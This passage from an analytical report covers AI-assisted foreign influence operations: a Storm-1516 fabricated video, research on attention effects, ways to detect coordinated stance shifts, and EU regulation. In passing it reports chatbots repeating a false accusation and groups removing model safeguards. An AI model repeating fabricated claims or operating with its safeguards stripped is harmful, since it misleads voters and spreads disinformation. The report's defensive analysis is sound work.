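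In the third case, a single video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in the state. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account, Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to users.

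None of these accounts includes a numerical opinion target. In internal reports, the Russian operators claimed success when news outlets picked up a story, which is a different goal from moving an audience's opinion from 0.4 to 0.5. Intermediate positions are also of little use for a fabricated accusation, because its effect depends on people hearing it and perhaps believing it.

Still, this is limited evidence that nobody uses such targets. OpenAI can see requests to its own models but not to an open model on someone else's computer. Software could also replace the number with a phrase such as "fairly supportive" before sending the prompt, so the number would never appear in it.

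### The dispute over impact

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion is still in question.

AI's effect on the production of influence campaigns is better established than its effect on their results, which are harder to measure. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of these campaigns. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that experiments had supported the worries about AI propaganda in principle, but that its usefulness in real campaigns remained difficult to establish.

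Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who co-direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, argue that researchers often look for the wrong effect. They explained their new study to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The study followed 11 invented stories that Storm-1516 had spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, such as one about his wife buying Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used "Cartier" in posts about Zelenskyy before, so the researchers could count how many people did afterwards. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of 8% of the conversation about him on X.

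Linvill thinks the aim was to change what people talk about, which can matter even if nobody changes their mind. For example, politicians may assume a belief is common because people often talk about it.

The 8% is a large share, but it measures attention rather than agreement, because a post mocking the Cartier story contains the same word as a post by someone who believes it. The 11 stories were also well documented, and stories that spread widely are more likely to be documented, so these may have spread more than most.

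This finding is compatible with the tiny effect in the eight-week field experiment, since people can talk about a story a lot without many of them changing their opinions. But it weakens the case for worrying about numerical control specifically. If the goal is attention, a campaign needs a memorable story and accounts with an audience, and a post with an opinion target of 0.6 may be less useful than one with a target of 1. The greater risk from precise targets would come from a campaign run by patient people who want to keep the trust of those who disagree with them, and the published cases don't include a clear example.

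### What defenders can do with the same measurements

Developers could run the matching test and a persuasion test before releasing a model. They should report how many levels of opinion the model can express, on which topics, and whether it refuses to argue one side more often than the other. If the model's weights are downloadable, they should also test a version without safeguards, because the groups in the New York Times investigation removed the safeguards.

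High accuracy in matching opinion targets wouldn't by itself be a reason to block a model. An honest writer may want a mildly supportive article, and a model that can't write one is less useful. The results are more helpful for deciding which threats to prepare for. If a model can write posts that express six distinct positions, and its mild posts persuade sceptics better than its strong ones, campaigns that shift opinion gradually deserve more attention. If its mild posts persuade nobody, defenders can concentrate on high-volume posting and fabricated stories.

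Platforms could audit their own AI features in the same way, by scoring a sample of posts before and after an editing tool changes them. They could also check whether their ranking systems show strong posts to more people than mild ones on the same side, because a campaign's choice of 0.6 over 0.9 has little effect if the platform rarely shows anyone the post at 0.6.

The measurements might also help detect coordination. Older bot networks could often be detected because they repeated themselves, but AI has made this sign less reliable, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). Software that rewrites every post can remove repeated wording, but the accounts' positions may still move together.

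Suppose 200 accounts each post once a week about compulsory voting, and each account's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. A shift of 0.05 would be too small to detect in any one account. But the change in the average across all 200 accounts from one week to another has a standard error of only 0.015, so the same shift would be easy to detect there. Averaging therefore helps the defender as well as the controller. Any constant bias in the judge model cancels when the defender subtracts one week's average from another's.

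Real people's stances also shift together, for instance after an election with low turnout, so a defender would need to compare the suspected accounts with similar ones that saw the same news. Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 groups of accounts are fake, and a test catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine groups. It would flag about 109 groups, only 9 of them fake. A shared shift in stance is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as common ownership, but never enough to justify removing accounts. This method is also only a proposal, and someone running fake accounts who knew about it could stagger their shifts.

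Linvill and Warren's method is more developed and needs less data. Most of their analysis needed only counts of posts containing certain words, and they read a sample of full posts as a check. This makes the method practical on X, where data access has become more expensive and complicated. It works only when a story has a distinctive word, so it would miss a slow change in how strongly people support a policy.

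Detecting a campaign doesn't undo its effects. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* also simulated defences, including moderators who post neutral content, filters on extreme posts and encouragement for quieter users to post more. These reduced the polarization that manipulators caused but generally didn't return it to its original level. Moderators who argued against the prevailing local opinion helped during an attack but could increase polarization when there was no attack, so a false alarm that triggered this response could do some harm.

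### What EU rules require

EU law doesn't limit how closely a model may match an opinion target. Several laws do cover parts of the problem.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and pay for independent audits. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. That could give them the posts of many accounts over time, which are the most important data for detecting coordinated shifts in stance.

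The AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Proving harm from mildly worded posts about compulsory voting would be difficult. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act lists harmful manipulation among those risks, so tests of persuasion and stance control would fit into the evaluations.

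The Act also requires disclosure. Developers must make AI-generated content detectable by machines, and people who publish deepfakes must label them as such. The labelling duty also covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving some existing systems more time, so the timetable may have changed.

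A separate regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label naming who paid for them. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Covert operators are unlikely to obey either disclosure rule, and people who modify an open model may be able to remove its marking. The duties on platforms are more promising because they don't depend on the operator's cooperation.
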